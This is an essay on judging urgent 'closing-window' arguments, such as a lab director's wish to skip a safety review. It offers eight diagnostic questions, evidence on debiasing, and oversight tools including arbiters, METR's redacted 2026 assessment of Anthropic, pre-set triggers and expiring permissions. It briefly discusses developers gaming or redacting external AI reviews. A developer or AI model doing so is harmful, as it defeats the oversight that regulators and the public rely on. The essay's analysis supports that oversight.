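A question about a closing-window argument is diagnostic if the answer is likely to differ depending on whether the urgency is well founded or merely convenient. Asking whether the director sounds sincere is not diagnostic, because motivated reasoners are sincere too. Eight questions are more useful:

1. Did the arguer want the same step before the urgency appeared, or would they want it even if AGI were decades away?
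2. Does the arguer drop a premise when it points the other way?
3. Do the same premises call for other steps that the arguer ignores?
4. What exactly closes, by when, and what observation would show that it is not closing?
5. Is the licensed step in proportion to the time it saves?
6. Is there reason to think the step works?
7. Would the arguer accept the same argument from a rival?
8. Does the arguer lose anything if people believe it?

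The questions about earlier wishes, rivals and losses (1, 7 and 8) test the person making the claim, and the other five test the argument. Answers about the person affect only how much to trust that person's word, so they matter less to a listener who can check the argument.

### Two proposals

The director proposes skipping the four-month safety review and releasing the model before the rival catches up. Someone who fears AI could make an equally urgent proposal. Suppose the head of an institute that studies how AI could escape human control tells her trustees that governments are negotiating a treaty to limit the largest training runs. She wants the institute to publish nothing until they sign it. She says some of its findings would help developers build more powerful AI, and if that happens before the limits apply, the treaty will come too late. Her argument would justify secrecy, which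 would also keep the work from the outside researchers who normally check it.

### Did the arguer already want the step?

The director had wanted to release the model for months, and would probably want to even if the rival were three years behind. That suggests the proposal did not come from the urgency, much as Oliver's enthusiasm for opera did not come from his concern for human welfare. The head of the institute, by contrast, has published everything for ten years and defended openness in print, so her proposal is a real change of mind.

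Another useful question is whether people still want the step once the danger has passed. Rotblat left the atomic bomb project when he learned that Germany had given up its own, but most of his colleagues stayed.

This question misleads when someone prepared early for a real danger, like the epidemiologist who had argued for a vaccine stockpile for ten years before an outbreak. A new wish can also be convenient. If the institute's head had lost faith in openness two months after critics found embarrassing errors in its last paper, her trustees would be right to wonder about the timing.

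### Do the premises apply in every direction?

Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality with Salamon and others, recommends several thought experiments for catching one's own motivated reasoning. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s ‘The Scout Mindset’* (2022) describes six of them. In the selective sceptic test, people ask whether they would find a piece of evidence convincing if it supported the opposite view. Galef once read a study which concluded that defensive, partisan thinking makes people successful. She disagreed, looked for flaws in its methods and found plenty. Then she imagined the study had reached the opposite conclusion, and realised she would have put it in her book. She went back over the studies she had planned to cite and dropped most of them.

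In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer examining arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker.

Altman warned about a compute overhang and then sought money for chips, and his critics accused him of dropping a premise. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who call superintelligence a weapon only when it suits them.

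The director expects the rival to catch up quickly because ideas spread quickly between laboratories. But if so, releasing the model will help the rival learn how it works, and so shorten the lead. The head of the institute thinks her findings show that AI is very dangerous, which is a reason to show them to the governments that are deciding whether to sign. Neither mentions these implications, so this question does not separate the two proposals.

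Someone who applies a premise in one place but not another may still be consistent. A 20% chance that a bridge is unsafe is a good reason to close it for inspection, but not to demolish it.

Asking about ignored steps can reveal a different inconsistency, between what people say and what they do. One example is the donors who decided that the far future mattered most but kept giving to the same charities.

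If the director really thought that every month counted, one would expect the laboratory to try to save time in other ways. It could have asked the reviewers to work faster or cancelled the five-week advertising campaign planned before the release, but it has done neither. The head of the institute, by contrast, is acting as if she believes in the danger. She has moved her files to computers with no internet connection and withdrawn from a conference where she was due to give the main lecture.

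This question can be unfair to people with limited skills or resources. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the comments on one of the group's blog posts, a reader told him that his actions did not match the urgency of his message. If Kokotajlo thought disaster was a year or two away, the reader asked, why had he not founded a campaign group or gone on TikTok? Kokotajlo replied that he had never been so confident about the date, that his skill was forecasting, and that other people were better at campaigning. He felt he was in a "double bind" because some critics accused him of panicking and others of not panicking enough. The fairest steps to ask about are those the arguer could easily take, such as postponing an advertising campaign.

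### What closes, and how much time does the step save?

The director has a good answer to "What closes, and when?" The director expects the rival to catch up in six months, and the rival's next model is due in two. If that model is far behind, the forecast is probably wrong.

The head of the institute has no such answer. Governments might sign the treaty next year, in twenty years or never. She cannot describe anything that would convince her it was safe to publish sooner, so her trustees would be approving secrecy with no end date.

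A claim is more suspect when the person making it can explain away any observation, as American intelligence officers did when nobody could find the expected Soviet missiles. But some opportunities to act are real even though nobody knows when they will end. A city should strengthen its buildings before an earthquake, even if nobody can say when one will strike. A precise date also doesn't make a plan wise, as the Japanese navy's calculations in 1941 showed.

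The next question is whether the step is in proportion to the time it saves. Skipping the review would save the director four months, but a one-month review would save three. The board would be giving up the whole review to save the last month. The head of the institute has forty unpublished findings, of which perhaps five could help a developer. Keeping the other thirty-five secret gains no time. Both proposals go too far. Salamon's point about time-scales adds to the case against the institute's plan, because people can manage without outside criticism much more easily for a few weeks than for years.

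Saving a little time can occasionally matter a great deal. Finishing a report two days earlier, for example, may change a law if the report would otherwise arrive the day after the legislature votes.

Listeners can also be biased, and may defend a four-month review only because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect this status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. The test is to ask someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction whether it would be good to change it in the other. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount happens to be best. Most quantities could take many values, and only a few of those are better than the values on either side, so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one of them.

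A board member who refuses to shorten the review to three months should therefore consider lengthening it to five. If that also seems wrong, there may be a good explanation. The reviewers may have arrived at four months by trial and error, changing the procedure may be disruptive, or the possible harm from a shorter review may be much greater than the possible gain. Bostrom and Ord discuss similar replies in their example of using technology to make people more intelligent.

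Bostrom and Ord add another story for people who object that change is too disruptive. A poison in the water supply slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and scientists restore it with a permanent treatment. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so people will become more intelligent than they originally were unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord take this as a sign that the treatment would have been worthwhile even without the poison. Similarly, suppose a staff shortage had already cut the laboratory's review to three months. If the board would not pay to restore the fourth month, it probably should not insist on keeping it now.

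The reversal test is less conclusive for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain the best value. It is therefore a good way to question the fourth month of the review, but it gives the director little support for abolishing all four months.

### Would the step work?

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interests. If nobody can write such a story, that is a serious warning, but a policy that passes the test may still be bad.

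The project gives the example of a plan to beat China to AGI and quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do next if it had AGI and China was a year behind. America could sabotage China's AI projects, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or simply enjoy faster economic growth for a year. Someone who has not chosen among these options does not yet have a plan for using the lead.

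The director's story has the same problem. The laboratory releases its model and announces its safety standards, but the rival is losing customers and has good reason to hurry. It might drop its own review. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified race game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. A game with volunteers is weak evidence about companies, but the director has no evidence that the rival would adopt the laboratory's standards. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that racing makes one's opponents more likely to race.

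The AI Futures Project found a gap in one of its own plans by writing the plan out as a story. The plan was for America and China to agree to pause before either had AI that could program better than any human. While writing, the project's members realised that each country would need technology to verify that the other was keeping the agreement, and that much of this technology did not exist. They then added a crash programme, earlier in the story, to develop it.

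The institute's secrecy plan has a similar flaw. The negotiators need ways to detect hidden training runs, and the institute has developed some, so publishing nothing may delay the treaty it is waiting for. This flaw is easier to fix than the one in the director's plan, since the institute could publish the detection methods and withhold only the dangerous findings. The director would have to persuade the rival to accept common standards, and if the rival were willing, there would be less need to rush the release.

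A detailed story can also mislead, because people tend to think events are more likely when they can easily imagine them. The AI Futures Project warns that writers can become too attached to one scenario, and recommends policies that would work in many. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), Britain's Government Office for Science combines six major uncertainties in different ways to describe five possible futures, so that officials can test their policies against each.

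The assumption that everyone follows their incentives may also be wrong. One reader objected that President Trump often doesn't. The AI Futures Project replied that relying on someone to act against their interests counts against a plan, but the plan may be reasonable if there is an argument that they will. Asking for evidence that a step works can also be unfair when the step is new, as the first vaccine was, because it has no track record.

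### Rivals and losses

In Galef's double standard test, people check whether they judge others by a standard they would not apply to themselves. In her example, a Democrat in 2009 considered his party's plan to abolish the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a bill. He imagined how he would have felt if President George W. Bush had used a similar tactic to pass a war budget, and admitted he would not have liked it at all.

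The director would be horrified if the rival skipped its safety review for fear of losing to the director. The head of the institute would call it a cover-up if an AI company hid its safety research until legislators had voted on a bill. Both proposals fail, so the question does not distinguish between them.

They could reply that they are more trustworthy than their rivals. This is sometimes a good reply. Hospitals, for example, can be trusted with morphine when most other businesses can't. But nearly everyone believes they are more trustworthy, so listeners should look for a difference that an outsider could confirm, such as a better safety record.

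Passing the test is not very reassuring either. According to *Against racing to AGI*, people who favour racing think the situation is like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Someone who holds this view can consistently say that the rival should race too, so the two sides could agree about the logic and still produce a disaster.

The last question is whether the arguer loses anything. The director's shares will rise if the board agrees. The head of the institute will lose publications, which she needs to win grants, although she will also escape her critics for a while. Her sacrifice makes it more likely that she is sincere, as Kokotajlo's did when he risked his OpenAI shares. But the people who gain from a warning sometimes know the most. A plumber who says a pipe is about to burst will earn money from the repair, but is also better than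 most at recognising a bad pipe.

Scott Alexander's warning that anyone can find a bias behind any opinion also applies to explaining opinions by what people stand to lose or gain. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind people's opinions on AI risk, found that some speakers thought researchers ignored the danger because it was unsettling, while others thought people warned about AI because it threatened their status.

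### Which answers deserve the most weight?

This table puts the questions in order, starting with the one that seems best at separating sound claims from convenient ones:

| Question | Director | Head of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| What closes, and by when? | The lead, in six months | No date |
| Does the step work? | No evidence that the rival would follow | It may delay the treaty |
| Is it in proportion? | No | No |
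| Does the arguer ignore other steps? | Yes | No |
| Does the arguer drop a premise? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the arguer already want it? | Yes | No |
| Does the arguer lose anything? | No | Yes, but also gains something |
| Would the arguer accept it from a rival? | No | No |

The order of these questions is a matter of judgement, since nobody has measured how well each one works. The top three concern things a sound argument needs, and other people can check the answers. A date comes first because it can prove wrong within weeks, whereas people may argue for years about whether a step would work. Ignored steps come next because changing behaviour takes more effort than changing words. Dropped premises are weaker evidence, since even people with good arguments seldom follow every implication.

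The question about rivals comes last because almost everyone fails it. Suppose that 90% of people with a convenient claim would reject the same claim from a rival, as would 80% of people with a sound one. If a listener thought a claim was 50% likely to be sound, learning that the arguer had failed this test would lower that to 47%. Now suppose that 60% of convenient claims lack a clear date, but only 15% of sound ones do. Learning that a claim lacked one would lower the probability from 50% to 20%.

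Adding up the answers would be a mistake. The head of the institute does better than the director on three questions and worse on one, but her plan could still delay the treaty, however sincere she is. Some of the answers also overlap. The director's earlier wishes and rising shares are both signs that the director's claim is convenient, so the board should count them only once.

Given these answers, the board and the trustees should both reject the proposals as written. A one-month review and a delay in publishing the five dangerous findings, with a date for reconsidering the delay, would be much easier to defend.

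People who know the questions can learn to give convincing answers to some of them. A director who has read the list can easily express deep reluctance and claim that a rival in the same position would be right to act the same way. Selling the shares would require a sacrifice, and naming a false deadline would be risky because the board might remember it. Listeners should therefore give more weight to answers that are hard to fake. The list is still useful if preparing for it leads the director to shorten the review instead of skipping it.

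### Do such questions improve judgement?

Nobody has tested these eight questions, but psychologists have tested similar ones. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and prompted others to consider the opposite of what they believed. Considering the opposite reduced bias more, both when people evaluated evidence on social issues and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality.

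*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes a prompt very similar to Galef's selective sceptic test. It asked people whether they would have thought as highly, or as poorly, of a study if it had reached the opposite conclusion. People who received the prompt were less biased towards studies that supported their views.

Asking why a figure might be wrong can help experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, sent a man with a ten-year-old Opel to 60 car mechanics and dealers. He told some that he thought the car should sell for 2,800 German marks and others that it should sell for 5,000, then asked for their estimates. People's estimates usually move towards a number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. Half of the experts first had to give reasons why the man's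 figure might be wrong, and it influenced them less than it did the others. Earlier studies had found that warning people about anchoring, or offering a prize for accuracy, did not help.

This suggests that a general reminder to be careful about the six-month figure will achieve little. The board should ask each member to write down reasons why the figure might be wrong. Those reasons have to be believable. Axt and To report that a related method, in which people explain an alternative to what they expect, had no effect when people found the alternative implausible.

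The evidence for training people in advance is more mixed. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with nearly 11,000 participants. On average, training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a typical trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its own methods, so the true effect may be smaller.

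Some individual results are more encouraging. *Debiasing Decisions* (2015) reports medium to large reductions in bias after a single session with a computer game or video. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (2025), Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues gave 40 minutes of training to more than half of the experts who assess national risks for one European country. Afterwards, the experts were less inclined to look only for evidence that would confirm what they already thought. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice with the test may explain some of the improvement. Experts who considered themselves less biased than other people were no less biased, so a director's confidence in their own objectivity is very weak evidence that they are objective.

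The experiment most relevant to urgency used a business case about whether to enter a car race despite signs of a mechanical problem. The researchers based the case on NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after take-off in 1986. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision-making* reports that trained participants gave fewer arguments for racing, which was the worse choice, and that their decisions improved by 29%. This was a single experiment, and the researchers wanted others to repeat it.

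The effects of training people to avoid bias may fade or fail to carry over to other decisions. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found only 12 adequate studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training, and only one of those checked whether people behaved differently in another setting. Most of the 12 found that training with games still had some effect, but Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that it substantially improves decisions in real life.

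A board would therefore do better to ask the questions while making the decision than to rely on a training course its members took last year. The experiments also mostly measured whether people became less biased, not whether they became better at recognising real deadlines. A board that considered the opposite of everything the director said could be even-handed and still be wrong about the rival.

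## What can be done when the evidence is secret or the answer unclear?

The eight questions don't help much if the director won't answer them. Suppose the director says that an informant has described the rival's next model, and that sharing the details would expose the informant and teach other laboratories how to build the model. The board can't check the evidence, and it can't easily check the reason for secrecy either, because explaining why a technical detail is dangerous may reveal it. A director who just wants to release the model could say the same thing as an honest one.

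### An arbiter both sides trust

In the discussion of Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay on AI timelines, a commenter called Vaniver pointed out that secrecy can leave a mistaken argument unanswered. In Vaniver's example, Alice avoids talking about biological weapons in public because terrorists might get ideas. If somebody writes an essay arguing that such weapons are too hard to use, Alice would rather let the public believe it than rebut it by explaining how to kill thousands of people.

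Taylor thought a trusted arbiter could examine secret reasons. Vaniver asked whether such people existed, since trust in an arbiter often depends on private information too, such as having talked to the arbiter and found them sensible. Taylor conceded that nobody is trusted by everyone, but thought two people could often find a third whom both trusted.

This is more practical for a board and a director than for the public, but the board must still decide how much to trust the arbiter. The director's claim raised the board's probability of a real window from 20% to 27%. If the arbiter would confirm 90% of real windows and 20% of false ones, a confirmation raises that probability to 63%. If the arbiter sees only the documents that the director selects, and so would confirm 60% of false windows instead of 20%, a confirmation raises it only to 36%.

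Another commenter suggested that people who can't share all their reasons could publish their probabilities, say how much of their case rests on technical views they are withholding, and share the rest. Suppose the director puts the chance of a real window at 80%, and the evidence the board can see raises the board's estimate from 20% to 40%. To justify going from 40% to 80%, the secret evidence would have to be six times as likely if the window were real as if it were not (a likelihood ratio of 6). The board can stay at 40% for now and ask an arbiter whether the secret evidence is that strong. It can also record the director's 80% and compare it with what happens.

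Even this may reveal too much. A comment in the same thread gave the example of the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified by savings that did not add up. The Soviets inferred that it had a secret use and built a copy. Similarly, a laboratory that says its case rests mostly on a secret technical idea tells competitors that there is an idea worth looking for.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

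In 2026 Anthropic and METR tried something close to Taylor's proposal. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the review from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's AI models for free.

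METR saw test scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, and forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. The estimates vary a good deal:

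| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but was much less sure of this.

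METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by explaining that Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and that METR could say that material had been removed and whether any findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive. The redactions therefore served Anthropic's commercial interests, though its stated reason may still have been a good one.

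Readers can infer more about the pace of progress than about its cause. METR's overall estimate is close to the 1.9 from the benchmarks, so the secret evidence does not seem to have moved it far, although it may have helped METR to discount the lowest figures. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was responsible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR reported finding no such bottlenecks, but readers cannot check this.

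Much depends on those missing parts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If finding methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. If the gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation would fail if AI were not the main cause or if a bottleneck were close, and the public can't check either.

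Mowshowitz thinks METR was implying that the secret evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR wrote that much of the secret evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Readers shouldn't count the gaps against METR, which was not free to fill them, or assume that the missing evidence would prove the case.

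METR was most useful when it compared what Anthropic said in public and in private. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. A private version added that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Outsiders could not have discovered this discrepancy, however carefully they studied Anthropic's motives. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

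### Can a company capture its arbiter?

An arbiter may come to favour the company it examines. METR needs Anthropic's permission to return, and Anthropic's chief executive had publicly recommended METR for this kind of work. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a separate assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but an evaluator who knows about a veto may write more cautiously from the start.

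However, METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the company that an earlier model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but called the company's evidence inadequate. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it had not set out to confirm its finding about the pace.

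Deception by the company may be a greater danger than capture. METR wrote in 2025 that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer who tried to game a review. A second arbiter not chosen by the company would help with both problems. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should obtain the full assessment, by subpoena if necessary.

### Triggers fixed in advance

The director and the board can also agree beforehand on what would justify a change of plan. Anthropic had set such a threshold for one of its own warnings. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

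In a stock market filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, its safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) notes that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

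The company's expectation that a threshold will be met is a reasonable trigger for a warning, because measurements arrive late and an unnecessary precaution often does little harm. But this largely lets the company decide when the threshold counts as met, which would be much more dangerous if meeting it allowed a step that was otherwise forbidden. For example, a director who already expects the rival to catch up could skip the review immediately if that expectation were enough. Expectations can be enough to add a check, but removing one should require an observation that somebody else can confirm.

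The rival's next model is due in two months. The board could agree today that the reviewers will finish early and report what they have if an outside evaluator finds that model nearly as good as the laboratory's own, and that they will otherwise take the full four months. The board should also decide what happens if the result is unclear, because even a numerical threshold can leave room for argument. METR's estimates for Anthropic, for example, fell on both sides of two.

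### Operation Warp Speed

Often the best way to save time is to carry on with other work during the review. The American government did this with COVID-19 vaccines in Operation Warp Speed, which it announced in May 2020. Vaccines usually take many years to develop, and the fastest until then, for mumps, had taken about four. The first two COVID-19 vaccines reached the American public within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence:

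| | Pfizer–BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Large trial began | 27 July 2020 | 27 July 2020 |
| Participants | about 44,000 | about 30,000 |
| First efficacy results | 9 November | 16 November |
| Emergency authorisation | 11 December | 18 December |

The government saved time by paying for production before it knew whether the vaccines worked. In August, it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Moderna for about $1.5 billion, three months before the company had results. Pfizer paid for its own research but had a similar advance order. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have lost money on unusable doses, but nobody would have been injected with them.

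Officials also kept a safety check that had become politically inconvenient. In October the Food and Drug Administration asked companies to follow at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. President Trump called this a "political hit job", because it ruled out authorisation before the November election.

Parallel work explains only part of the speed. Scientists had studied similar viruses for years, and the epidemic was so severe that infections accumulated quickly in the trials. Pfizer's main result was based on 170 cases, 162 of them among people who had received a placebo. Production fell short of the original aim of 300 million doses by January 2021. Companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

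The director could copy the method by preparing the launch and drafting the proposed industry standards while the reviewers work. If these preparations cost $20 million and there is a 10% chance that the reviewers stop the release, the expected waste is $2 million. In the earlier model of reviewing or acting, preparing during the review makes the window more likely to still be open when the review ends.

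Unlike a vaccine in a warehouse, an AI model can do harm before it is released. Laboratories use new models in their own research before the public sees them, and Brinsa points out that some are never released. A review that takes place during this internal use may find a danger too late, so there should be at least a short check before employees get access.

### Permissions that expire

If the board lets the director skip a check, it can make the permission temporary. It could let the laboratory omit the outside review for this one release and require a new vote before the next. An expiry date is stronger than a date to reconsider, because the permission ends if no one makes a decision, and the people who want to keep it have to make their case again. For the head of the institute, an expiry date would mean publishing the five dangerous findings in a year unless the trustees voted to keep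 them secret.

Temporary powers still tend to persist. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which included 16 surveillance provisions due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two.

One of those two, section 215, let the government demand business records. The National Security Agency used it to secretly collect the phone records of a large number of Americans. A secret court had to renew permission for the programme about every 90 days, and it usually heard only from the government. By August 2013, 14 judges had approved the programme 34 times. In 2014 an independent federal board with access to classified evidence reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015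 a federal appeals court that had heard both sides ruled that section 215 did not authorise the programme.

As the court shows, an expiry date and an arbiter may achieve little when nobody presents the other side. But Section 215 was due to expire in June 2015, which forced Congress to vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. The board should therefore ask for new evidence at each renewal and appoint someone to argue against renewal.

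### When there is no time for a procedure

An arbiter who starts work only after someone raises an alarm will often finish too late. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks. If AI was improving at twice its earlier speed, it advanced as much in that time as it once did in 22 weeks. In the early weeks of COVID-19, when infections were doubling every few days, an assessment that took this long would have been useless.

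People can prepare for some emergencies by choosing an arbiter in advance and arranging for the arbiter to see the secret evidence. They can also let someone act first and face a review immediately afterwards. American law, for example, lets the attorney general begin some emergency surveillance without a court order, but requires an application to the court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use what it collected.

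This arrangement suits steps that people can stop or undo. The director could release an AI model to only a few customers and still withdraw it a week later. If the laboratory published the model's weights, a review seven days later could find that this was a mistake but couldn't undo it.
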